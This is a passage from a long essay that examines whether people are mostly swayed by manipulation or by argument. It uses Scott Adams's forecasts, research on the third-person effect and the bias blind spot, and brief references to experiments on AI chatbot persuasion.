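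None of these conversations was a debate in Alexander's sense, because one party had a fixed position, was allowed to lie, and had no opponent. They show that information-heavy argument from a single speaker works about equally well for true and false claims when listeners cannot check it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes nearer to his conditions. It reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI debaters than after consulting one AI adviser, even if they already held strong views. Debate also made people less likely to abandon a correct belief. But the format itself can favor one debater. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that when debaters took turns, the second speaker did better.

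### People who want a justification

All these experiments asked people for the right answer. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2022) argues that in politics people often want something else. People enjoy believing that their own party is decent and its opponents are dangerous, and saying so wins them friends. But as Kunda argued, people can believe what they want only if they find reasons that look good enough. Williams calls this limit the rationalisation constraint.

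When millions of people want reasons for the same belief, others compete to supply them in return for money, attention or status. This competition draws the best talent into justifying whatever the audience already wants to think. The suppliers seldom need to lie, because they can choose which facts to emphasise. Williams cites research showing that newspapers with Democratic readers give more coverage to Republican scandals, and those with Republican readers give more coverage to Democratic ones.

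There is quite good evidence that newspapers follow their readers' politics. In the research Williams cites, an American newspaper's political slant matched its readers' politics, and two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two papers picked at random. This also counts against the view that most people are led by manipulation.

The evidence about motives is weaker. A reader may choose a newspaper that shares her views because she thinks it is more accurate. Williams replies that some people will pay to avoid the other side's arguments. That is harder to explain as a search for truth, though some of them may find those arguments unpleasant. He calls his article speculative. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, he said that people want accuracy in the overwhelming majority of cases, and that the exceptions are mainly when they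 argue for their own interests or show loyalty to a group.

The rationalisation constraint also gives true claims a small advantage. Someone who spreads a falsehood that others can easily expose must first persuade the audience not to trust whoever would expose it. The American radio host Rush Limbaugh did this by calling government, academia, science and the media "the Four Corners of Deceit".

### When the truth has the advantage

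Williams points out that ideas rarely fail as visibly as products do. A buyer whose new umbrella breaks will not go back to the shop, but a voter cannot test a theory of inflation by using it. The puzzle-solvers could test an argument in their heads, unlike the students with physics questions. When Jones and colleagues told students the right answer after each conversation, the students learned whom to trust. They followed a chatbot 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent.

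Checking even a few claims would help. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, about 23 per cent of its factual claims were plainly false, compared with 4.5 per cent when it argued against them. A participant who looked up three claims at random would have had about a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one falsehood in the first case and a 13 per cent chance in the second. Finding one should therefore roughly quadruple her odds that the chatbot was arguing for a conspiracy theory.

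Looking up claims doesn't protect listeners from a speaker who makes only true claims but leaves out other relevant facts. They need to hear from an opponent who knows what is missing. Correction worked well on the conspiracy theories, where a second conversation with the chatbot about its false claims brought belief down to 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and from the same kind of chatbot that had misled the participants. A listener who hears only one partisan channel may never get a correction, and one who wants reassurance can ignore it.

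True arguments have the largest advantage where people can check a claim, hear both sides and lose something by being wrong. An engineer choosing steel for a bridge usually meets all three conditions. A voter judging a trade treaty has some access to both sides, but can check little and loses almost nothing by being wrong.

### Choosing between argument and manipulation

Suppose a campaigner wants the city to build a tram line. She thinks a manipulative campaign would win 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the tram is a good idea. An honest one would win 60 per cent of the time if the tram is a good idea and 40 per cent if it is not. If her judgement on such questions is right 90 per cent of the time, manipulation gives the city the better outcome 66 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for honest argument. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, manipulation drops to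 54 per cent, while honest argument stays at 60. On these figures, manipulation gives the city better results than honest argument only if she is right more than 75 per cent of the time, and most campaigners are more confident in their judgement than they should be.

The 10-point bonus for manipulation may also be too high. In the large British chatbot experiments, telling the chatbot to use facts changed opinions more than any of the seven alternatives, though other techniques got more signatures. Deceivers also risk being caught. In Liu's quiz, people who had seen through one of Claude's false arguments afterwards followed its advice 61 per cent of the time instead of 73.

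Honest argument works poorly for someone who is wrong and only wants to win, as it did for the chatbot that had to promote conspiracies with accurate claims. Campaigners who care about the right answer can still appeal to emotion. Alexander says that people should use symmetric weapons, if only because their opponents will, but should not rely on them in the long run. A health institute that makes a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer is using a symmetric weapon without deceiving anyone, and viewers can check the film's claims about smoking.

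## Why the view flatters those who hold it

Plenty of intelligent people hold the manipulation view, although the experiments go against most of it. Scott Alexander explains this by saying that the view comforts clever people whose cleverness has not brought them success. If he is right, such people would find it attractive whether or not it was true.

### Alexander's diagnosis of Adams

Alexander traces Adams's doctrine to two convictions that sit badly together and a third that reconciles them:

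1. I am cleverer than other people.
2. I keep losing to people who are less clever than I am.
3. So other people must be irrational, and they follow whoever plays on their biases. I have noticed this and they have not, so I am cleverer than they are after all.

Most of the jokes in *Dilbert* depend on step 2. The brilliant, hard-working engineers get little, while their boss, who is neither clever nor hard-working, collects the bonuses. Adams was also disappointed whenever he tried something other than cartoons. His vitamin-enriched burrito, the Dilberito, flopped. His restaurant declined while he fiddled with the windows, on the theory that light was the key to the business.

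Someone who runs into the limits of his intellect could decide that he is less clever than he thought, or that success takes other abilities too. It hurts less to look down on intellect and take pride in having moved on to persuasion and hypnosis. Alexander calls this a reaction formation, Freud's term for replacing an unbearable feeling with its opposite.

Adams's fiction fits this reading. In *God's Debris* (2001), the wisest man in the world describes five levels of awareness. People at the second level believe what authorities tell them, and people at the fourth trust science and are arrogant towards those below. The Avatar, at the fifth, understands that the mind is "an illusion generator, not a window to reality". In this scheme, whoever sees that minds are unreliable ranks above those who trust science. Adams insisted that the book was only a thought experiment, which weakens it as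 evidence of his beliefs, though he made an Avatar the hero of the sequel.

The diagnosis of Adams is still guesswork about a dead man's motives, based mostly on his books. One fan told Alexander that people who had heard Adams talk for thousands of hours might understand him better than someone who had read some old blog posts, and Alexander called this a fair criticism.

His objection to step 2 is stronger, because it does not depend on guessing what Adams was thinking. People who envy persuaders tend to compare an ordinary engineer with an extraordinary persuader. Alexander suggests comparing people who rank equally high in their own skill. If Dilbert is better at technical work than 80 per cent of people, his counterpart in persuasion might be a used-car salesman, who probably earns less. Trump's counterpart in technical work would be someone like Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher with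 a couple of billion dollars. These pairings are rough guesses, but they show how a person can feel that he always loses to persuaders because he has looked only at the most successful ones.

### Joining the few who are awake

The blogger Gavin Leech noticed a similar pattern in people who had suffered no particular disappointment. He was puzzled that anyone could think Russian agents had subverted American politics for about half a million dollars, when Michael Bloomberg had spent $1.1 billion on a failed presidential campaign. Many academic theories make a similar claim about hidden influence. Marxists speak of false consciousness, meaning that workers accept ideas that serve the people who exploit them, and followers of Noam Chomsky say the media manufacture the public's consent.

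According to these theories, their own readers are brainwashed, and Leech asked why so many readers enjoy being told so. Leech's answer is that a reader who accepts the painful accusation that her opinions were programmed can then claim to have broken free and joined "a little pocket of knowledge in a corrupt and stupid world". Next she thinks that somebody ought to take charge of the people who are still brainwashed.

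Opponents of these theories also dismiss thousands of intelligent people as dupes when they say that whole university departments have fallen for an ideology. Leech admits to having written off anthropology and sociology for about four years before finding good scholars in both.

Leech accepts that false consciousness exists, and gives the British working class's affection for the monarchy as an example. But the accusation is hard to take back, and the accused cannot answer it, since anything they say may itself be a product of false consciousness. Leech therefore prefers to start by assuming that other people have different values, aims or prior beliefs, which we can at least check by asking them.

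### The third-person effect

It is easier to ask people how readily they and others fall for things than to measure a wish to feel superior. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison became interested in the question around 1950, when he heard about leaflets that Japan had aimed at black American soldiers on Iwo Jima during the Second World War. The leaflets said that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender. Davison found no sign that any soldier did, but the army withdrew the unit the next day. If the leaflets had any effect, it was on officers who feared what the soldiers might think.

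Davison later asked West German journalists how much influence newspaper editorials had. They often replied that editorials had little effect on "people like you and me" but probably swayed the ordinary reader. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), he proposed that most people think a persuasive message in the media affects others more than themselves, and that they sometimes act on this belief. He supported this with four small surveys of 25 to 35 people each. *The Third Person Effect*, a blog post about the article, quotes a larger example. In two American surveys in 1945, nearly four out of five people said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude to Jews. In one of the surveys, more than half expected it to change other people's attitudes.

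A 1999 review counted 45 published articles that had looked for the gap, and all 45 had found it. A meta-analysis of 32 studies the following year found a correlation of 0.50, which is large for this field, although student volunteers showed a bigger gap than random samples. Vincent Price and David Tewksbury tested whether the gap appeared only because people answered the two questions side by side. They asked some participants only about themselves and others only about other people, and the gap was the same.

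The best sign that vanity plays a part is that the gap can reverse. In one study, undergraduates thought cigarette advertisements would influence others more than themselves, but campaigns against smoking and drink-driving would influence themselves more than others. People seem quite willing to admit being influenced towards something admirable.

*Behind the third-person effect* (2001) reports that people judge the effect of media on others by something like the magic bullet theory, in which more exposure simply means more effect, but take more conditions into account when they judge the effect on themselves. Support for censorship was strongest among people with paternalistic attitudes. Other studies have linked the third-person effect to support for censoring pornography, television violence and rap lyrics, but not news or political content.

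Davison ended his article by asking whether people overestimate a message's effect on others or underestimate its effect on themselves. Members of the public who predicted the results of Broockman and Kalla's tests of political messages greatly overestimated how far the messages would move people. They may also have misjudged the effect on themselves, but nobody tested that.

### When the confidence is deserved

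A person who says she is harder to fool than others may be right. *Why we should rethink the third-person effect* (Lyons, 2022) made this point with three nationally representative surveys totaling 10,004 people. Researchers had usually subtracted people's ratings of themselves from their ratings of others and called the difference a bias, without checking how well anyone did.

Even a large majority can be better than average. Suppose 80 people in 100 fall for one false story in ten, and the other 20 fall for six in ten. The average is then two in ten, so 80 per cent of people could truthfully say they are half as easy to fool as the average person. If gullibility is concentrated like this, as the economics of email scams suggests, most people would show a third-person effect without being mistaken.

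Ranking people avoids the problem, because half of them must be in the bottom half. Lyons and colleagues asked Americans to judge whether headlines were accurate and to rank themselves against everyone else. According to the University of Utah, about 90 per cent put themselves above average, and three in four overestimated their rank. On average, people placed themselves 22 percentiles too high, and about one in five was too high by 50 percentiles or more. Overconfident people were also more likely to visit untrustworthy websites and worse at telling true claims about current events from false ones.

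So some of the confidence is justified, but much of it comes from the people with the least reason to be confident. After forty years of research, scholars still disagree about how to measure the third-person effect. In *Another Point of View*, a set of replies to a 2023 review of the field, some ask whether it is real.

### Worrying about other people's gullibility

Many people who don't read Scott Adams share his low opinion of the public's resistance to manipulation, and worry about fake news. Altay and Acerbi think research shows that alarm about misinformation is often exaggerated, so in *Misinformation Is a Threat Because (Other) People are Gullible* they investigated why it is so common.

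Two studies together included 600 people in Britain and 601 in the United States, about half in each study. In the first, people said how dangerous they thought misinformation was, for instance whether "fake news" threatened society. They also answered questions testing five possible explanations for their views: dislike of new technology, a belief that social problems have simple causes and solutions, a belief that the world is dangerous, a low opinion of everybody's ability to spot falsehoods, and the third-person effect.

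The third-person effect had the strongest correlation with worry in both countries, at 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. No other explanation exceeded 0.17. A correlation of 0.3 is modest and accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences in worry between people, so other factors explain most of them.

The table shows how much people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that each group could identify false or misleading news. The midpoint, 4, means they neither agreed nor disagreed.

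| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| I can | 5.14 | 5.13 |
| My friends and family can | 4.18 | 4.17 |
| People in general can | 3.47 | 3.27 |

Overall, 77 per cent of participants thought that people in general were more vulnerable than they themselves were, and 18 per cent thought the opposite. Worry was associated mainly with a low opinion of people in general, but was not clearly related to participants' opinions of their friends and family.

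In the second study, people saw real headlines about the dangers of misinformation, taken from news outlets' Facebook pages. Those who worried more said they were more willing to like and share them. The study did not measure whether they did, and most people who say they would share a headline do not share it.

In the published version, Altay and Acerbi (2023) describe the studies as surveys, which cannot show which belief came first. Reading alarming articles about misinformation may convince people that the public is gullible. Still, Altay and Acerbi suggest that the third-person effect helps explain why many Democrats like the idea that fake news won the 2016 election for Trump. The reasoning is close to Alexander's three steps, with a party in place of a cartoonist: we had the better arguments, we lost, so somebody must have fooled the voters. If the idea is wrong, it is also bad for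 democracy. Altay and Acerbi cite research in which Americans who thought misinformation swayed others more than themselves were less satisfied with their elections.

### The bias blind spot

People also think that others are more biased than they are themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight well-known biases to students in a Stanford psychology seminar, including the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The descriptions called each an "effect" or a "tendency" so that students wouldn't become defensive. The students rated how strongly they and other people showed each bias, from 1 (not at all) through 5 (somewhat) to 9 (strongly).

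| | Own rating | Rating of others |
|---|---|---|
| Eight biases, compared with the average American (24 students) | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Eight biases, compared with classmates (30 students, the next year) | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work will take, compared with classmates | 5.68 | 5.05 |

The first gap might be accurate, since Stanford psychology students could well be less biased than the average American. The second gap can't be accurate, because the classmates were the same people who filled in the survey. If everyone had judged correctly, the students' average rating of themselves would have matched their average rating of their classmates. A third survey, of 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport, found the same pattern among non-students.

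The last row of the table is the best evidence on whether vanity explains all this. The students did not rate themselves better than their classmates at meeting deadlines or speaking in public, and if anything rated themselves worse. People know when they have missed a deadline, but they do not notice themselves taking credit for luck. Pronin (2007) argues that people judge others by their actions but look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, and find none because bias mostly works without their awareness.

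Vanity is hard to rule out, though. To prepare the airport survey, Pronin and colleagues had six judges rate 16 biases for how aware people become of them and how badly they reflect on a person. The biases people fail to notice were mostly the embarrassing ones too, so the researchers could not fully separate vanity from lack of awareness.

Pronin and colleagues told participants who had rated themselves better than average how this bias could have affected their ratings. The participants still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

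Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested whether intelligence helps people see their own biases, and found that it did not. Students who did better on tests of thinking ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. People who claimed to be freest of a bias were generally no better at avoiding it when tested. The *New Yorker* covered the study under the misleading headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues say twice that most biases are less common among people with more cognitive ability. So a clever person may be right to think she is less biased than others in many ways, though her cleverness doesn't help her see the biases she has.

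The blind spot may also come from how people interpret the questions. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports strong evidence that the blind spot exists and finds the most support for this explanation. For instance, someone asked to rate herself and then other people may assume that the researcher expects a difference. If so, the ratings are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than Pronin's explanation requires.

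### Knowing one's own excuses

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni thinks that the belief in other people's stupidity comes mostly from ordinary habits of mind, and he describes three.

The first is naive realism, the feeling that one sees the world as it is. People who disagree then seem mistaken, and those who still disagree after an explanation seem stupid. *Objectivity in the eye of the beholder* also names naive realism as a source of the blind spot, along with the wish to think well of oneself.

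The second explanation is distance. People can think of many reasons why a friend might disagree with them, but they see strangers as a crowd with no reasons. This fits Altay and Acerbi's table, in which friends and family ranked between oneself and people in general. It also fits the Stanford survey, in which students rated their own parents as less biased than the average American and about as biased as themselves.

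The third is correspondence bias, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character rather than their situation. Mastroianni illustrates it with his first trip to New York, at 19, when a woman at the airport offered him a taxi and led him to an unmarked car in a parking garage. He got in, and in the end she only overcharged him. A reader who doesn't know his circumstances may conclude that he was a fool, but he remembers that he was young, that he was trying to be polite and that each step seemed reasonable at the time.

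All this makes it easy to reach Adams's conclusion without hurting one's pride. A voter who reads about a trade treaty, makes up her mind and then meets people who voted the other way knows how they voted but hasn't seen what they read. She can easily suppose that they fell for a slogan.

The conclusion can still be convenient. Students at elite universities in China told Mastroianni, in almost the same words each time, that the government had to censor the internet because uneducated people might try to overthrow it. They said they could safely use software to get around the censorship because they were educated. This is the third-person effect used to justify a national policy.

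### What the charge of flattery can show

Flattering beliefs are sometimes true. A good surgeon enjoys believing that she operates better than most of her colleagues, and she may be right. So the fact that the manipulation view pleases Adams does not show that it is false.

Because the view flatters those who hold it, their belief can be poor evidence that it is true. Suppose that 60 per cent of proud and disappointed people would hold the view if it were true, and 50 per cent if it were false. Learning that one of them holds it should raise an undecided listener's confidence in the view from 50 to only about 55 per cent. Suppose also that among people with strong reason to hope the view is false, such as teachers of debating, 30 per cent would accept it if it were true and 5 per cent if it were false. Learning that one of them accepts it should raise the same listener's confidence to about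 86 per cent.

The discount applies only to claims that someone asks others to take on trust. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, gives the example of people who put no confidence in climate researchers' reports because they think oil money has biased the researchers. That is reasonable when they cannot check the reports. If Adams had produced a randomised experiment in which slogans beat arguments by 15 points, his motives would not have changed the size of the effect.

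If the view flatters someone who holds it, she has reason to check it harder than a belief she dislikes. Kunda's student, who wanted to do well at university, stopped searching her memory once she had found enough good marks. Someone who believes the manipulation view may similarly remember the people she thought foolish for not listening to her, and forget those who did listen or who turned out to be right.

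Adams's defenders say he could not have been flattering himself, because his theory covered him too. One of them added that he taught persuasion so that people would notice when others used it on them. Alexander replied that *Win Bigly* is full of tips and checklists for persuading others. In his last message to his fans, Adams said the book had trained "an army of citizens how to be more persuasive", and that they were right to see this as "a minor super power".

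The defenders are right that Adams told stories against himself and ranked himself in the lowest of his three grades of persuader. But people can admit to bias and still have the blind spot. The Stanford students rated their own bias slightly above "somewhat", and rated that of the average American and their average classmate higher. In Adams's theory, even a persuader of the lowest grade ranks above the great majority, who do not know that anyone is persuading them. Leech's first stage, in which people accept that they too were brainwashed, is part of what makes the second so satisfying.

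Believing that the public is sensible also has its attractions, since it lets a person feel generous and look down on cynics. Mercier and Alexander both argue for a living, so it suits them if argument works. Alexander more or less concedes this when he writes, after psychoanalysing Adams at length, that "everyone does whatever they do for psychological reasons".

Mastroianni openly prefers the kinder view. He tells readers that they will often be right whether they believe people are stupid or smart, and asks which they would like to be right about. That is a good question for deciding how to treat strangers. But someone who uses it to decide how often strangers follow slogans is choosing the answer they prefer, as Kunda's student did with her marks.

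## Why the view is hard to test

Researchers have tested the premises of the manipulation view one at a time, but Adams and many others hold it as a general account of who wins and why, which is much harder to test. Its believers can explain any result afterwards, and they seldom hear about persuaders who failed. They can also stretch the word "persuasion" until it covers good arguments. And when they argue for the view, they rely on the ability to follow arguments, which they say most people lack.

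### Explaining any result afterwards

If we judge who the better persuader was by who won, no election could count against the claim that the better persuader always wins. Adams avoided this mistake when he predicted, more than a year before the vote, that Trump would win, but he was less careful elsewhere.

In the introduction to the sequel to *God's Debris*, which Alexander quotes, Adams said he had used hypnosis techniques in the first book to make readers feel euphoric enlightenment. About half of those who emailed him reported euphoria or something like it. Others wrote angry letters listing the book's logical and factual errors. Adams agreed that the book was full of flaws, but he suspected that these readers were suffering from "a kind of cognitive dissonance (brain cramp)", which he said people get when something disturbs their worldview. Psychologists use the term for the discomfort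 of holding conflicting beliefs.

Adams took delight as a sign that the hypnosis had worked and anger as a sign that the book had shaken the reader. Only indifferent readers would have counted against him, and they rarely write to an author. A simpler explanation for the angry letters is that the readers had found errors that Adams admits were in the book. He could have tested his techniques by giving some readers a version without them and asking both groups how they felt.

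He read Trump's behaviour in the same way. On Manifold he said that people who don't know the technique see Trump as impulsive and chaotic, while people trained in persuasion see that he is "just shaking the box", or directing attention. If disciplined and chaotic speeches both count as signs of skill, a speech's style can't show whether the speaker has it.

In June 2016 Adams called Clinton's attempts to frighten voters about Trump "solid-gold persuasion". He expected her numbers to improve, at least until Trump found a counter-move. Either a rise or a fall would therefore have counted as evidence of persuasive skill, hers or Trump's. That autumn, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Dilbert’ creator*, he gave Trump a 98 per cent chance because Clinton's side had branded Trump's supporters as Nazis and racists, so he was now treating much the same tactic as the reason she would lose.

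Defenders can explain away failed forecasts in the same way. In 2020 Adams wrote that if Joe Biden won, Republicans would be hunted and his readers would most likely be dead within a year. Alexander reports that some defenders say he meant hunting metaphorically, though Adams had also said that the police would stand down. Others point to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, but that was the killing of one prominent man five years later, not of a large share of ordinary Republicans. A defender could also call the forecast a joke, but Alexander doubts that someone as funny as Adams would have told such an unfunny one.

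### Failures that nobody counts

Adams was proud of having said, on the day Trump first used the nickname "Low-energy Jeb", that it would finish Jeb Bush. He also claimed to have predicted the fall of Ben Carson, a retired surgeon in the same race, after Trump acted out a mocking version of Carson's story about a knife and a belt buckle. But 17 well-known candidates ran for the Republican nomination, and since Trump won, the other 16 all lost, whether he had mocked them or not. Testing whether the mockery mattered would require comparing how fast support fell for mocked and ignored candidates who had started at similar levels.

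The same problem affects judgements about persuaders in general. Suppose 10,000 people study persuasion techniques that do nothing, and one in 1,000 becomes famous through luck or some other talent. The ten celebrities will credit the techniques, and a researcher who studies only celebrities will find that all ten used them. The researcher will miss the 9,990 people who studied the same techniques and did not become famous.

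Alexander jokes that every few months some clever people in San Francisco try to make themselves charismatic, as many have tried and failed before them. His explanation, which he admits he has no evidence for, is that people who set out to change themselves find some techniques that work and many more that only make them feel changed, and they can't easily tell which they have found. If he is right, a persuader's own confidence is poor evidence of skill.

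### When good reasons count as persuasion

Adams told *Manifold* that Trump's techniques included changing "how you think about the world", but a mathematical proof does that too. If persuasion is defined that widely, the claim that it decides elections is almost trivially true, since voters have to get their opinions from somewhere. The manipulation view is the bolder claim that cues and tricks decide them. A believer can defend the trivial claim when challenged and then return to the bolder one.

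One of Adams's successes depends on this ambiguity. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and many people feared a war. Adams confidently predicted that Iran would do little, because overwhelming American military power would make a serious response suicidal. Iran gave warning of its counterstrike, which killed nobody. Adams credited both Trump's persuasion and the credibility of the threat. But a credible threat is a strong reason to back down. Adams's forecast succeeded because he assumed that Iran's leaders would respond to that reason, so it is evidence that people follow reasons.

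Alexander says that Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias, two American commentators, reach far more people than Adams did, mostly because readers think they are knowledgeable and likely to be right. If their success is credited to persuasion rather than facts, no success could be credited to facts. Researchers can avoid this problem by having judges sort messages into arguments and cues before anyone knows which ones worked.

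### Using facts to show that facts fail

The economist Tim Harford (2017) concluded in *The Problem With Facts* that facts seem "toothless", and gave three reasons why they lose to lies. First, a simple falsehood is easier to remember than a complicated correction. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read about a warehouse fire and learned that the paint mentioned earlier had never been there. They remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke. Second, facts are boring. Of 1.2 million internet users in one study, only 4 per cent had read ten news articles and two opinion pieces in three months. Third, facts can threaten people. In a 2011 trial, wary parents who learned that vaccines do not cause autism accepted it but became less willing to vaccinate.

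On Slate Star Codex, Alexander pointed out that Harford was using facts to try to convince readers of this view. He suspected an unspoken premise that Harford and his readers can follow evidence but some other group cannot. He also complained that Harford's article, which was about people who never check their beliefs, didn't mention that the original backfire result had not held up. Alexander called these objections "slightly unfair", because Harford had probably exaggerated for effect and the vaccine trial was not the study that failed to replicate.

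The best defense of Harford is that he can use evidence to argue that most people ignore facts without contradicting himself. The claim allows that some people don't ignore facts, and an article with a lot of evidence can reach them. Harford says openly that facts help people who are seeking the truth. A claim can also be true even if it is awkward to argue for, just as "nobody reads long articles" might be true when it appears in a long article.

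Anyone who gives this reply has to say who the exceptions are without simply picking the people who agree. Feeling like an exception is not enough. Suppose one person in five follows the evidence on political questions. If all of these people believe they follow it, and 80 per cent of everyone else believes the same of themselves, then a person who believes this has only about a 24 per cent chance of being right.

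Harford does better than most people who make this argument because he offers a way to identify the exceptions. He cites research by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which scientifically curious people, unlike scientifically knowledgeable ones, did not split along party lines. The researchers measured curiosity partly by what people chose to read, so the measure did not depend on whether someone accepted the evidence. This is a real answer to the testing problem, but other researchers need to check the finding, since a larger study did not replicate Kahan's similar finding about numerate people.

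How much people care about the truth depends on the subject. A man may want the truth about his mortgage but only want to win an argument about immigration. If so, facts fail to persuade in some conversations rather than with most people, and a campaigner can look for conversations where they work.

Harford's main example is also better evidence that facts persuade people than he allows. In a 1969 memo, a tobacco company described doubt as the best way to compete with "the 'body of fact' that exists in the mind of the general public". The company was worried because facts had already reached people. Doubt protected the industry for decades, but the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42 per cent in 1965 to around one in ten now, partly because of taxes and smoking bans.

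Adams relied on facts too. When the host of *Manifold* praised him for predicting Trump's victory in 2016, he replied, "it's actually better than that", because he had made the prediction in 2015. He evidently expected this fact about his record to impress listeners.

### Adams's forecasts

Adams recommended his view as a filter that predicts events well, so it is reasonable to judge him by his record. In August 2015 he gave Trump a 98 per cent chance of winning, when prediction markets, where people bet on events, put Trump's chance of winning even the Republican nomination at about 5 per cent. A month later, in The Daily Beast's *‘Dilbert’ Creator on How Trump Is Like The Founding Fathers & Jesus* (2015), he predicted a "mega-landslide". He did not bet on it, although at those prices anyone 98 per cent sure would have expected to make a fortune.

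He was vague about why Trump would win. He told the Daily Beast that Trump also had "a whole lot of lucky circumstances". The following year, the libertarian magazine *Reason* reported that he credited Trump's success almost entirely to persuasion, not to the weak Republican field or the issue of immigration. *Reason* also reported that he changed his prediction from a tight win to a landslide only after October 2015, which does not fit the September interview. Without one written forecast, it is hard to say exactly what he predicted.

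Trump won the 2016 election narrowly. He lost the popular vote and carried the deciding states by small margins. The margin matters more here than the win, because a persuader who can lead people at will should win easily, while a candidate can win narrowly for many reasons unrelated to persuasion.

Adams's later record is poor. He gave Biden no chance of winning the 2020 Democratic nomination, and in June 2020 he put Trump's chance of re-election at 100 per cent. Alexander also cites Adams's forecasts that a major presidential candidate would die of COVID-19 and that the Supreme Court would overturn the 2024 election. Politico, which publishes an annual list of the worst political predictions, said Adams had appeared on it more than anyone else.

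Alexander says that every big prediction Adams made after 2015 failed, which is a little harsh given the one about Iran. A list of his worst predictions also leaves out the good ones, just as the hosts of *Manifold* discussed two successes and no failures. But some of his correct predictions were easy, such as that Trump would not choose the socialist Bernie Sanders as his running mate.

Alexander compares Adams to an investor who predicts a crash every year and looks like a genius in 2008. Adams had said for decades that the charming fool beats the clever engineer, and in 2015 a candidate appeared who fitted that story. Scott Aaronson makes the same point on Shtetl-Optimized, writing that someone who thinks charlatans always win will often be proved right and often be wrong.

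### What one good forecast is worth

Bayesian updating shows how much credit the 2015 prediction deserves. Suppose that before 2015 a listener gave a 1 per cent chance to the theory that master persuaders win and that Trump is one, because commentators have many theories of elections and most are wrong. She compares it with a conventional theory, under which Trump had a 5 per cent chance of winning in 2016 and a 50 per cent chance in 2020.

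| | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if the rival is true | Her confidence in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | | | 1% |
| Trump wins in 2016 | 98% | 5% | 16.5% |
| Trump loses in 2020 | 2% | 50% | 0.8% |

The victory is almost 20 times as likely under the theory as under its rival, so her odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 5. She should take Adams much more seriously but still think he is probably wrong. The defeat is 25 times as likely under the rival, so it more than cancels the gain. A correct prediction made with 98 per cent confidence in an even race only doubles her odds, so it takes about five to make up for one failure.

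The figures favour Adams's theory because he gave Trump a 100 per cent chance in 2020, which, taken literally, means a defeat would refute the theory completely. But they also understate the support it got from 2016, because the markets' 5 per cent was for the nomination, and the presidency was less likely still. If the rival had given Trump a 2.5 per cent chance of becoming president, the theory's probability would have risen to 28 per cent after 2016 and fallen to 1.6 per cent after 2020.

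The choice of rival explanation matters more. Someone who thought Trump would win because voters wanted less immigration might have put his chances at 90 per cent. His victory would then hardly have helped anyone choose between that explanation and Adams's.

A defender could explain Trump's 2020 defeat by saying that Biden turned out to be the better persuader. But a theory that identifies the better persuader by who won can't predict an election. In 2015 it would have given no reason to put Trump's chances above the market's 5 per cent, so his victory would have left the theory's probability at 1 per cent. A defender who explains 2020 this way can't also count 2016 as evidence for the theory.

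### What a fair test looks like

To test forecasts like Adams's, researchers could choose 40 past elections from around the world in which the betting was even. Judges who did not know the results would watch recordings of the candidates and write down who was the better persuader. If persuasive skill had no link to winning, the judges would pick about 20 winners, and they would pick 27 or more only about one time in fifty. So the researchers could announce beforehand that fewer than 27 would count against the theory. A small advantage for skilled persuaders might not produce 27 correct picks, but if the better persuader won 98 per cent of the time, the judges would pick about 39 winners.

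In this design, the judges commit to their judgments first, so they cannot explain the results after the fact. Every election in the set counts, so failures are not forgotten. The design cannot show why the skilled candidates won, since they might also have had better policies.

Testing the view takes a randomised experiment like the one proposed for the tram line, with a control group, a group that hears a plain argument and a group that meets a persuader instead of seeing the slogan. Since the claim is that persuaders can lead people at will, a coin toss should decide which side the persuader argues for. Researchers would also have to report every session, including the dull ones, and say in advance what result would count against the claim, for instance that the persuader did no better than the plain argument. So far, the study by Broockman and colleagues comes closest to testing professional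 judgement. In it, campaign professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages would work.

People who disagree about the answer are the best ones to design such a test. Alexander praises two teams that had reached opposite conclusions about the backfire effect and then ran a joint study. All four researchers had a say in the method, and they checked the results independently. The side that turns out to be wrong in such a study has much less room to complain about the design.

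### Testing the claim that people are rational

People who think the public is rational can protect their view just as well. If a voter moves towards new evidence, they can say she is learning from it. If she doesn't change her mind, they can say she already had good grounds for her opinion, and if she moves away, that she must distrust the source. Motivated and rational updating can look exactly alike, so someone who believes in rationality can always find a starting belief that makes her response seem rational.

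Carla was rational to doubt the bypass more after reading her newspaper's report, but only because the example stipulated that she had so little trust in the paper. With a real reader, researchers see only that belief has fallen, and they can always work out a level of distrust that would justify the fall. Levy's claim that tired people are right to follow defaults more often is hard to test for a similar reason.

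Researchers can solve this problem by measuring trust before they show the evidence. If Carla says beforehand that the newspaper is right about traffic 70 per cent of the time, its report should raise her confidence from 50 to 70 per cent. If her confidence falls instead, that is evidence that she is not responding rationally. She might say that she distrusts the paper only on bypasses. Researchers could also ask her about bypasses in advance, and see whether her answer predicts how she treats a report that she likes as well as one that she dislikes.

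Thaler's experiment on news sources came close to this standard, and the 9-point gap it found counts against the claim that people are perfectly rational. Most defenders of the public say only that people are broadly rational, which could be compatible with a gap of 9 points, or 20, or 40. Before they see the next result, they should say how large a gap would change their minds.
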